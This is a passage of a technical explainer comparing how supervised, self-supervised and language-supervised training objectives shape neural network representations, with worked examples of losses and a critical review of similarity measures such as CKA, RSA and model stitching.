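# How the training objective shapes what neural networks represent: supervised, self-supervised and language-supervised learning compared

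## What does each training objective ask a network to do?

A training objective is the loss that a neural network learns to minimise, together with the task that defines the loss. An image or language model might learn to name the object in a photograph, to recognise two crops as parts of the same picture, or to fill in missing words or image patches. Whatever the task, the network turns each input into lists of numbers, called representations, as it computes its answer. Engineers often want the representations more than the answer, because they can train a network once on a large body of data and then reuse its representations for other tasks. If the objective shapes the representations, it also affects those later tasks, but if it hardly matters, engineers can choose an objective based on cost and the available data.

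### Layers, encoders and the vision transformer

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network did on a batch of examples, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. An encoder is the part of a network that turns inputs into representations for later use.

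Two kinds of image encoder recur in this research. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and ends by averaging over all positions, leaving 2,048 numbers per image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. A learned linear map turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Another learned vector, the class token or CLS token, goes in front, so the sequence has 197 tokens.

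The tokens then pass through a stack of identical blocks, 12 in the "Base" size (86 million weights) and 24 in "Large" (307 million). In each block, self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. In the original design, the final state of the CLS token represents the whole image. A ViT has at least two possible representations of the image, the CLS token and the average of the patch tokens, and objectives differ in which they train directly.

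### Naming the label

Supervised classification trains a network to predict a human-given label. The network gives each class a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(correct label)

A probability of 0.8 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Features that help to separate the classes lower the loss. A dog's pose, or the lawn behind it, is useful only as far as it helps to predict the label. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) argued that this wastes information, because it reduces everything in an image to one concept from a list of a few thousand.

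### Contrastive learning

Self-supervised learning builds its training task from unlabelled data. For images, the task usually relies on augmentations, which are random changes such as cropping, recolouring or blurring. Augmenting one photograph twice gives two views of it, and contrastive learning trains the network to represent these views similarly to each other and differently from other images.

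The standard loss is InfoNCE. The name comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, who defined it as the cross-entropy of picking the one matching sample out of a set. It is still the common starting point: *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) proposes corrections to it. With s for the similarity between two outputs (the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1) and τ for a constant called the temperature,

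loss = −log [ exp(s_match/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the matching view and all the others.

For example, a view might have a similarity of 0.9 to its match and similarities of 0.1 and 0.0 to views of two other images, with the temperature τ set to 0.5. Dividing the similarities by τ gives 1.8, 0.2 and 0. Their exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.00, which sum to 8.27. The match's share of the total is 6.05/8.27 = 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the similarity of 0.1 rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, the losses in the same two cases are 0.0005 and 0.31, so a low temperature makes the loss depend almost entirely on images whose similarity is close to the match's.

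SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), draws its non-matching views from the current batch. With 8,192 images in a batch, each matching pair is compared with 16,382 other views. MoCo, introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019), avoids such large batches by storing outputs from recent batches in a queue. A second encoder computes these outputs. It is a slow moving average of the main encoder, keeping 99.9% of its old weights at each step, so that the stored outputs stay comparable. He, Fan and colleagues also point out that InfoNCE with K non-matching samples is the loss of an ordinary classifier with K + 1 classes. Unlike in supervised classification, the classes are individual images, and their targets shift as the encoder changes.

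A contrastive loss falls when the representation keeps information that the augmentations don't change and that distinguishes one image from the rest. The loss doesn't depend on category, so it pushes apart the representations of photographs of two different spaniels, as it does for any two different photographs.

SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a projection head, a small network on top of the encoder that researchers discard after training. Chen and colleagues found that classification was more than ten percentage points better with the layer beneath the head than with the head's output. They conjectured that a head trained to ignore augmentations drops information, such as colour or orientation, that a later task may need.

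### Non-contrastive learning

Non-contrastive methods train a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, without pushing the outputs for different images apart. A network can do this perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image, but it then learns nothing. This failure is called collapse, and each method needs a way to prevent it.

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which uses two networks. The "online" network receives one view and is trained to predict, through an extra module called the predictor, the "target" network's output for the other view. The loss for one direction is 2 − 2s, where s is again the cosine similarity. Training adjusts only the online network, and the target's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. The loss does not rule out collapse. Grill and colleagues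 did not observe it, and hypothesised that the predictor and the slow target together make collapsed solutions unstable.

Barlow Twins puts the safeguard into the loss. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, take the outputs for two views of a batch and compute the correlation C between every output dimension of one and every output dimension of the other:

loss = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ C_ij²  (second sum over i ≠ j)

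The first term of the Barlow Twins loss trains each output dimension to correlate with itself across views. The second, weighted by λ = 0.005, trains different dimensions to carry different information. A constant output has no correlations, so it cannot satisfy the first term. Zbontar and colleagues compared the second term to the repulsion in InfoNCE, and later proofs made the connection more precise.

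The loss in *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) has three terms. The invariance term is the squared distance between the network's outputs for two views of the same image. The variance term penalises any output dimension whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1. The covariance term pushes the covariances between different dimensions towards zero by penalising the sum of their squares. The terms have weights of 25, 25 and 1, respectively.

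DINO again uses two networks, a student and a teacher whose weights are an average of the student's past weights. Each turns a view into a probability distribution over K outputs that have no predefined meaning, and the student minimises the cross-entropy −Σ P_teacher log P_student. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones and so has to infer the whole from a part. To prevent collapse, Caron and colleagues subtract a running mean from the teacher's output so that no single dimension dominates, and sharpen its distribution with a low temperature so that it doesn't become uniform. In a ViT, the projection head takes the CLS token as input, so this loss trains the CLS token directly and the patch tokens only through it. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) lists iBOT, EsViT and DINOv2 among the models that followed.

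### Filling in missing patches

Masked image modelling hides part of a picture and trains the network to predict it from the rest, with no term in the loss that compares one image with another. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) call this token-level supervision because the loss applies to individual patches, in contrast to the image-level supervision of contrastive learning.

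*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which removes 75% of an image's patches at random. The encoder processes only the remaining 49. A small decoder then receives the encoded patches, along with placeholders for the missing ones, and outputs pixel values. The loss is the mean squared error on only the missing patches, and the decoder is discarded after training. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the placeholders in the encoder's input, replaces the decoder with a single linear layer and uses the absolute error. Both groups say they mask heavily because images are redundant. A network can often fill in a missing patch by copying its neighbours, whereas predicting a missing word requires some understanding of the sentence. BERT, the masked language model that inspired this work, hides only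 15% of its tokens.

Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, argued that raw pixels are a poor target because predicting them uses capacity on fine detail and short-range patterns. BEiT instead hides roughly 40% of an image's patches and predicts a "visual token" for each, which is one of 8,192 codes assigned by a separate network trained beforehand. The argument has not held up well for accuracy. When He and colleagues used such codes as MAE's targets, accuracy after further training on labels was 85.3%, against 85.4% for pixels normalised patch by patch.

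### Pairing images with captions

Language supervision trains an image encoder on images paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into a shared space. For a batch of N images and their captions, CLIP computes all N × N similarities and uses an InfoNCE loss to train the encoders to match each image to its caption and each caption to its image. N is 32,768, and the temperature is learned during training. Radford and colleagues first tried predicting the words of each caption, but this was far slower. The encoders lower the contrastive loss by representing whatever distinguishes a caption from the others in the batch, so they gain little from representing visual detail that no caption mentions. Earlier papers on learning from captions variously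 called the approach unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, so these labels are a poor guide to which loss a model uses.

SigLIP, a later variant from Google, drops the softmax. It treats each of the N × N pairs as a separate yes-or-no question:

loss for a pair = −log σ(z(ts + b))

Here σ is the logistic function, z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and t and b are learned numbers. The term for each pair no longer depends on the other pairs in the batch.

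### Removing noise

Diffusion models generate images, but their training is also a prediction task. The procedure mixes a clean image with random noise,

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

and the network, given the noisy image and the noise level, predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. With a near 1 the picture is almost clean and local texture goes a long way; with a near 0 only a rough guess at the layout is possible. One network has to handle the whole range. Text-to-image generators receive a caption as a further input, which brings language in by another door. A diffusion model has no designated encoder output, so researchers choose a layer and a noise level at which to read its representations.

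### Predicting text

Next-token prediction, the objective of the GPT models and of most large language models since, trains a network to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it:

loss = −Σ log p(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

A next-token model can attend only to tokens before the one it predicts, since it would otherwise copy that token. Masked language modelling, as in BERT, hides some tokens and predicts them by attending to the text on both sides. The loss has the same form but is summed only over the hidden tokens. A next-token model therefore learns from about 1,000 predictions in a 1,000-token text, while BERT learns from about 150.

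Google trained T5, an encoder-decoder model, to fill in missing spans of text. Training replaces short runs of tokens with numbered markers. The encoder processes the altered text using attention in both directions, and the decoder writes out the missing runs one token at a time. Within its own output, the decoder can attend only to tokens it has already written.

### Why the effect of the objective is hard to isolate

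Objectives rarely arrive alone. The settings below come from the original papers.

| Method | Source | Network | Training images | Augmentations | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | He and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | crop, flip, colour, greyscale | 200 |
| SimCLR | Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50 and wider | 1.28 million | crop, flip, strong colour, blur | 1,000 |
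| BEiT | Bao and colleagues | ViT-Base | 1.2 million | crop, flip, colour | 800 |
| MAE | He and colleagues | ViT-Large | 1.28 million | crop | 800 |
| CLIP | Radford and colleagues | ResNets and ViTs | 400 million, with captions | crop | 32 |

A difference between CLIP and SimCLR could come from CLIP's captions, its 300 times as many images, or its lack of colour changes during training. Other differences are less visible. BEiT's targets carry information from outside its own training set, because its codes come from a tokeniser that OpenAI had trained on a much larger image collection. BEiT also comes in versions before and after further training on labels, and *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of vision transformers, used the version without labels to keep them from affecting the comparison.

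*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares SimCLR with supervised training, using the same ResNet-50 architecture, 50,000 images and optimiser for both. However, the comparison did not match training length or augmentations: SimCLR ran for 1,300 passes through the images with strong augmentations, and the supervised network ran for 300 with mild ones.

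A matched comparison keeps data, architecture and training budget the same and changes only the objective. Some pairs of methods are nearly matched by design. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg have similar architectures, with a shared encoder and projection head for both views, so an experimenter can swap one loss for another without changing the rest.

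Augmentations are harder to match because they define the task in contrastive learning. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of colour distortion from one eighth to full, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while that of a supervised network fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Any shared setting therefore favours one method over another. Training budgets are also hard to match. An MAE encoder processes a quarter of each image per pass, while SimCLR processes two full views, so the same number of passes requires different amounts of computation.

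BERT and GPT differ both in what they predict and in which tokens each position can attend to, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Researchers can train a masked model with backward-only attention, but they can't train an ordinary next-token model with two-way attention, because it could then attend to the tokens it has to predict.

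## How can one tell whether two networks have learned the same representation?

To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same n images through both and records the numbers that a chosen layer produces. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. A column in X has no special connection to the same-numbered column in Y, because the starting weights are random and swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights leading into and out of them, leaves a network's output unchanged. The layers may also differ in size.

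A feature may also be spread over several neurons. If one network represents an image as (a, b) and another as ((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2), no neuron in the first matches a neuron in the second. Yet the second representation is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so it contains the same information and every pair of images is the same distance apart in both.

A measure of similarity has to ignore some differences between representations and count others. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes this as choosing which properties to treat as arbitrary, such as the order of the dimensions, and which to treat as fundamental. It does not claim that its own choice is the correct one.

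### Which differences should a measure ignore?

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi et al., 2019) argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotations (including reflections and reorderings of neurons) and uniform rescaling, which multiplies every number by the same constant. Some earlier measures ignored every invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions more than others. One argument for this is that the next layer can undo any such map by adjusting its weights.

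Kornblith and colleagues had two objections to similarity measures that are unchanged by every invertible linear map. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test images, such a measure generally gives every pair of networks the same score. For example, with three images and three neurons, a linear map can carry any three independent points onto any other three independent points. Second, these measures discard scale, which carries information. Networks trained from different random seeds tend to agree on the directions in which images vary most, and stretching a minor direction changes which images are close together.

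"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested several measures on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. The paper's preferred measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for pairs of directions that correlate strongly across the two networks, did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time, depending on the variant.

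### Comparing the geometry

CKA compares two networks' patterns of similarity among the same images. After subtracting each column's mean from X and Y, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation takes the dot product between every pair of images in each network, which gives two n-by-n tables, and computes the cosine between the tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are the same up to a constant factor.

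Suppose that three images have the one-dimensional representations (1, 0, −1) in one network and (2, −1, −1) in another. Both are centred. Then YᵀX = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, XᵀX = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and YᵀY = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so CKA = 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75. Both networks separate the first image from the third, but the first network puts the second image halfway between them, while the second puts it in the same place as the third. If the second network's values were (10, 0, −10) or (−1, 0, 1), CKA would be 1.

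Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of images in each network and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. In the example, the distances for images 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 1 in one network and 3, 3 and 0 in the other, so the rank correlation is 0.5. CKA and RSA differ even on three images because RSA uses only the order of the distances.

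Neighbour overlap uses only the closest images. It lists each image's k nearest neighbours in each network and computes the share that are on both lists. If six of ten neighbours are on both lists, the overlap is 0.6. A common variant, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct images on the two lists, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. The score for the two networks is the average over all images.

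### Testing what a representation can do

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the frozen representations from one layer of a network. Its accuracy on new images measures how well a linear classifier can predict some property, such as the object's class, from that layer. Two networks can have equal probe accuracy even if they arrange the images very differently in their representations. Probes for object class also tend to score poorly on early layers, even in a good network.

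Stitching tests whether parts of two networks work together. The researcher takes the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freezes both, and trains a simple layer s to connect them. The stitching penalty is

penalty = error(upper A ∘ s ∘ lower B) − error(A)

with s chosen to make the error as small as possible. In convolutional networks, s usually applies one linear map at every position in the image. The result has a direction, as B's lower layers may work well in A when A's do not work in B. The penalty can also be negative, if B's lower layers are better than the ones they replace.

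| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform rescaling | Are the same images similar in both networks, with the largest contrasts counting most? |
| RSA | Rotation, rescaling, any change that preserves the order of the distances | Do the distances between images have the same ranking? |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that preserves each image's nearest neighbours | Are the same images closest together? |
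| Linear probe | Any invertible linear map | Can a linear classifier read a given property from this layer? |
| Stitching | Any change that the stitching layer can undo or the upper layers disregard | Can one network's upper layers use the other's lower layers? |

None of these scores identifies what two networks have in common, as *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) points out. To find out, researchers compare the networks' individual features, for instance with sparse autoencoders.

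### When CKA and stitching disagree

A CKA of 0.6 between a supervised and a self-supervised network is hard to interpret without knowing the CKA between two supervised networks. The usual reference point is the seed baseline, the score for two networks that differ only in their random seed. If changing the objective changes the score no more than changing the seed does, the measure has not detected an effect of the objective.

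In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) applied both CKA and stitching to a supervised network and a SimCLR network. Both were ResNet-18s, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, but the supervised network's training images were cropped and mirrored, which are much milder augmentations than SimCLR usually uses.

CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, which made them less similar by this measure than two supervised networks with different seeds. However, stitching worked in both directions, and the penalty was at most 3%, in the same range as for supervised networks with different seeds.

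Both results can be true because CKA counts every direction in which the representations vary, while the stitching penalty depends only on the information the upper layers need to classify the input. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 random numbers to a representation. A stitching layer can give these numbers zero weight, so the penalty stays at zero, but CKA falls. If the original representation has 512 uncorrelated dimensions and all dimensions, old and new, have equal variance, CKA between the original and padded versions is √(512/1,512), or about 0.58.

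SimCLR could produce a similar difference without any random numbers, because its loss separates even images of the same class, and a classifier's upper layers can ignore what distinguishes them. Bansal and colleagues concluded that the two networks differ only in directions that don't matter for classification.

Later work gives reason to doubt the word "superficially". The argument assumes that the stitching layer translates between representations and adds little computation of its own. Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption by stitching an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high at later layers but low at early ones, so a low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence of what training has done.

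In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a more basic test of whether each layer in a network scores as most similar to itself. With a stitching layer trained on class labels, as in the SimCLR comparison, only 64% of layers in ResNet-18s and 24% in small vision transformers did. With CKA, all layers did in both. They traced the failures to stitching layers that produce activations unlike any the upper layers normally receive, but that still lead to the right class. Training the stitching layer to reproduce the target activations, without using labels, solved the problem on this test.

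Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers. If the noise forms one cluster per class, this may work because a linear map can move each cluster to a place that the upper layers assign to the right class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that such results occur because ordinary stitching doesn't test which input changes each network ignores. It also warns that matching activations directly can be too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers never use.

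The CIFAR-10 result therefore supports a narrower claim than Bansal and colleagues made. SimCLR and supervised training both preserved the class information in a form that a linear map could pass to the other network's upper layers, but the rest of the geometry differed more than a change of seed would explain. Theory allows both to be true. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to derive a bound on the error after stitching. High alignment can thus guarantee a low stitching error, but the error can also be low without it.

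### Why can CKA mislead?

CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. Suppose two networks each have one direction with variance 100 and another with variance 1. If the high-variance directions are perfectly correlated and the low-variance ones are uncorrelated, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. The average squared correlation from CCA, which ignores variance, is 0.5. Whether the low-variance direction matters depends on what the network uses it for.

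Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested this on the language model BERT. They deleted the directions of a layer's representation one by one, starting with those of lowest variance, and used the seed baseline as the threshold for a detectable change. In the last layer, CKA did not cross that threshold until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

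A variant of CCA crossed the threshold much earlier, with 55% of directions deleted and probe accuracy at 75%. But it was too sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same network. Ding and colleagues preferred the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It was more consistent than CKA or the CCA variant, but its average advantage was slight. Across the language tests, its rank correlation with differences in behaviour was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for CKA.

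Two networks can be as similar as two training runs with different random seeds and still behave differently on unusual inputs, which complicates the use of seeds as a baseline. Among 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning, accuracy was similar on ordinary test sentences but ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to defeat a word-matching shortcut. Differences in the models' representations partly tracked these differences in accuracy.

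CKA can also come out very low for representations that are almost identical. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when one copies a representation and moves a single image's point further and further away. CKA between the original and the copy tends towards

(1/(n − 1)) × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where x is the moved point's original position and D is the effective number of dimensions. With 10,000 images, a point of average length and D = 100, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 points have not moved. Neighbour overlap would change only for the moved image and the images that had it as a neighbour.

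The outlier has to move a long way for this to happen, but moving a whole group of images has a similar effect at shorter distances. Davari and colleagues shifted one class of CIFAR-10 images in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA fell almost to zero, but a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. They also retrained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. They made all its layers look alike, or made the chart of similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree, while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%.

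Networks have to be trained deliberately to draw Christmas trees, and Davari and colleagues say that many of these problems may not arise in ordinary use. They are most worried about networks with unknown or uncontrolled training procedures, such as models downloaded from public collections, which many comparisons of objectives use. They advise using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity its measure captures.

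### Do newer benchmarks identify a best measure?

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests with a known or assumed right answer, such as whether a measure can separate networks trained with different strengths of augmentation. No measure consistently did best. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity, which researchers use much less often, ranked first for vision models.

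In ResNet-18s trained on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CKA and Jaccard similarity both perfectly separated networks that had learned to rely on planted shortcuts to different degrees. They were much worse at ranking networks that differed only in their random seed, where the rank correlation with differences in the networks' outputs was 0.30 for CKA and 0.36 for Jaccard similarity. The tests used only the last hidden layer of classifiers, so the measures may rank differently for self-supervised networks or middle layers.

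Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, included self-supervised networks among 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet. They grouped the models by architecture and by whether training used labels, then tested how well each similarity measure separated the groups. Their score, d′, is the average similarity within groups minus the average between groups, divided by the typical spread. RSA scored 3.95, matching individual neurons 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and unrestricted linear prediction 2.02. Among the last three, which fit one representation to another, the methods that allowed more freedom in the fit separated the groups less well.

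A high d′ counts in a measure's favour only if the groups really differ. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, networks from different families may sometimes converge, and a measure that separates them well is then detecting something other than what they share. Augmentations and training budgets also varied between the models, so the separation between supervised and self-supervised networks can't be attributed to the objective alone. More recent work hasn't identified a best measure either. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which proposes new measures and tests them on ReSi, still describes performance as "very task-dependent".

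### A checklist for reading comparisons

- **Which layer?** Early layers can look alike even when one network is untrained. In a vision transformer, it also matters whether the comparison uses the CLS token or the average of the patch tokens.
- **Which images, and how many?** *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA settle down at about ten images per ImageNet class, though versions that emphasise close neighbours need more. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA can be spuriously high, depending on the ratio of features to images.
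- **Which seed baseline?** It should come from the same layer, images and measure as the main comparison, and preferably from several pairs of seeds.
- **Which measure?** A high CKA can hide differences in low-variance directions, and a low stitching penalty can hide differences in everything the upper layers don't use. If only one measure is reported, the conclusion should be no broader than the question that measure answers.

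## At what depth do image models trained with different objectives diverge?

Supervised and contrastive training produce similar first layers and task-specific last layers. This is roughly what one would expect, because a loss acts directly only on a network's output and influences the lower layers through training. Masked image modelling, however, differs from both contrastive and non-contrastive learning within the first few layers of a vision transformer.

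### Labels and SimCLR: similar until the final layers

In 2021, Grigg and colleagues compared SimCLR with supervised classification at every layer of a ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 images and three random seeds for each method. A ResNet consists of blocks that each compute an adjustment and add it to their input:

output = input + adjustment(input)

Measured by CKA, the two networks' adjustments were similar only in the very early layers, where both may learn the same simple edge detectors. Their running totals stayed similar until the last group of blocks, where they diverged rapidly.

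Grigg and colleagues concluded that the two methods learn similar representations by dissimilar means. But some of the similarity in the middle layers may be left over from earlier ones, because residual connections make each block add to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose both networks pass the same one-dimensional signal, with variance 9, into a block, and each block adds its own unrelated signal with variance 1. CKA between the two added signals is 0, but CKA between the two blocks' outputs is (9/10)² = 0.81. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) gives a similar warning that high CKA between a vision transformer's layers may partly reflect residual connections.

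To study the final layers, Grigg and colleagues made two randomly augmented copies of the test images and computed CKA between a network's representations of them. In SimCLR, CKA rose with depth, most steeply at the end, so the network was becoming insensitive to the augmentations. In the supervised network, it fell until the last group of blocks and then recovered slightly, even though the augmentations in its test were milder. They also computed CKA between each layer and the class labels. This rose with depth in both networks, but much faster in the last blocks of the supervised one, where the features of each class shrink towards a single point.

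SimCLR therefore learned to separate the classes without labels, whereas supervised training did not make the network insensitive to augmentations. However, the two models were also trained with different augmentations and for different lengths of time, which could also have contributed to their divergence in the later layers.

*TextTeacher* (2026) found that small vision transformers that differed only in their random seed were also similar in early layers but varied substantially in deep ones. Some of the divergence in deep layers would therefore appear even if the objective stayed the same. Adding language guidance during training made the deep layers more alike across seeds, so the amount of variation between seeds can also depend on the objective.

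The difference in later layers between classifiers and other models seems to extend beyond ResNets on CIFAR-10. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that Mahaut and Baroni found that layers at similar depths tend to be the most alike across vision models, but that classifiers discard more of an image's low-level statistics in their later layers.

### Masked image modelling diverges early

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compared three ViT-Base models trained on ImageNet: MAE, DINO and MoCo v3, a version of MoCo for vision transformers. The representations of MoCo v3 and DINO, which both train by matching views, corresponded closely, layer by layer, until the last three of the 12 blocks. MAE's representations were very different from both. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of the layers in MoCo v3 and DINO, and the rest resembled the second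 half.

The gap was largest in the attention and normalisation layers and much smaller in the fully connected layers, which process each token separately. This suggests that the objective mainly changes how a network combines information from different parts of the image. Shekhar and colleagues also classified images by their 20 nearest neighbours after each block. MAE's accuracy began to diverge from MoCo v3's after the third block.

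Two more comparisons suggest that the loss is the cause. MSN hides patches of its input, as MAE does, but trains by matching views, and its representations were closer to those of MoCo v3 and DINO than to MAE's. Architecture also mattered less than the objective. A convolutional network and a vision transformer that both learned by matching views had higher CKA with each other than two vision transformers did when one was trained to match views and the other to fill in patches.

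*Teaching Matters* (2022), which covers six ViT-Base models (CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE, BEiT and a supervised classifier), reports a smaller difference. In the final block, MAE's CLS token was as similar to those of DINO and MoCo v3 as to BEiT's, although MAE's loss doesn't train the CLS token directly. The patch tokens of MAE, DINO and MoCo v3 were also highly similar.

The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because whether a CKA score counts as high depends on what it is compared with. Shekhar and colleagues compared models at every depth and judged MAE against the unusually close match between MoCo v3 and DINO. "Teaching Matters" compared final layers and included models that were less alike.

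CLIP's patch tokens had little similarity to those of the supervised or self-supervised models, whereas the supervised model's patch tokens were comparatively similar to those of DINO and MoCo v3. "Teaching Matters" attributes the low similarity between CLIP and the supervised model to losses that train only the CLS token, which leaves the final patch tokens free to vary. That can't be the whole explanation, because DINO's loss also trains only the CLS token directly, yet its patch tokens were more similar to the supervised model's than CLIP's were.

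### Where does each model direct its attention?

Park and colleagues compared attention in MoCo v3 and SimMIM, using ViT-Base models trained on ImageNet. They measured attention distance, which is the average distance between a token and the tokens it draws on, weighted by how much it draws on each. In the later layers, this distance was much greater in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM.

MoCo v3's late attention was also almost the same for every token. Two patches in different parts of a picture had nearly identical attention maps, both of which traced the shape of the main object. Park and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information:

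NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) · H(k))

Here q is the position of the token that the layer is updating, k is the position it attends to, I is the mutual information between the two and H is entropy. NMI is 0 if all tokens attend to the same places, because q then gives no information about k, and 1 if each token attends only to itself. In the later layers, MoCo v3 had a much lower NMI than SimMIM. DINO followed MoCo v3's pattern, while MAE and BEiT followed SimMIM's.

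When every token has the same attention map, the layer adds nearly the same vector to all of them. The tokens of one image then move together without becoming easier to tell apart, while different images move away from each other. SimMIM's layers instead spread out the tokens within each image and hardly separated the images. Park and colleagues use this difference to explain why MoCo v3 does better at identifying the object in a picture with a linear probe, and SimMIM does better at locating objects after further training.

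"Teaching Matters" extends the comparison to CLIP and supervised training. In all six models, attention distance dipped around layers 3 to 6, then rose again in all but MAE and BEiT. The late layers of DINO and MoCo v3 attended to the main object, while those of MAE and BEiT attended to more varied parts of the image. In CLIP and the supervised model, attention settled on the same few scattered patches across many heads and layers. The paper hypothesises that these layers no longer analyse the scene and instead prepare the final answer.

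SigLIP 2 may show a related effect. *RADIO1D* (2026) found three patch tokens in SigLIP 2's output that act as summaries of the whole image, whereas the features of DINOv3, the latest DINO model, vary smoothly over each object. However, the three tokens were in the same positions in every image, unlike the scattered patches in "Teaching Matters", which moved from image to image.

All six models had "offset local" heads, in which every token attends to a neighbour in a fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. These heads are one way for a vision transformer to register how neighbouring features are arranged, which it has to learn to do but a convolutional filter does by design. In the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 models, they occurred mostly in the first three to six layers, while in MAE and BEiT they also occurred deeper. By layers 3 to 6, all six models also had heads whose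 attention picked out the foreground object about as well as that of any head in later layers.

### Shape, texture and fine detail

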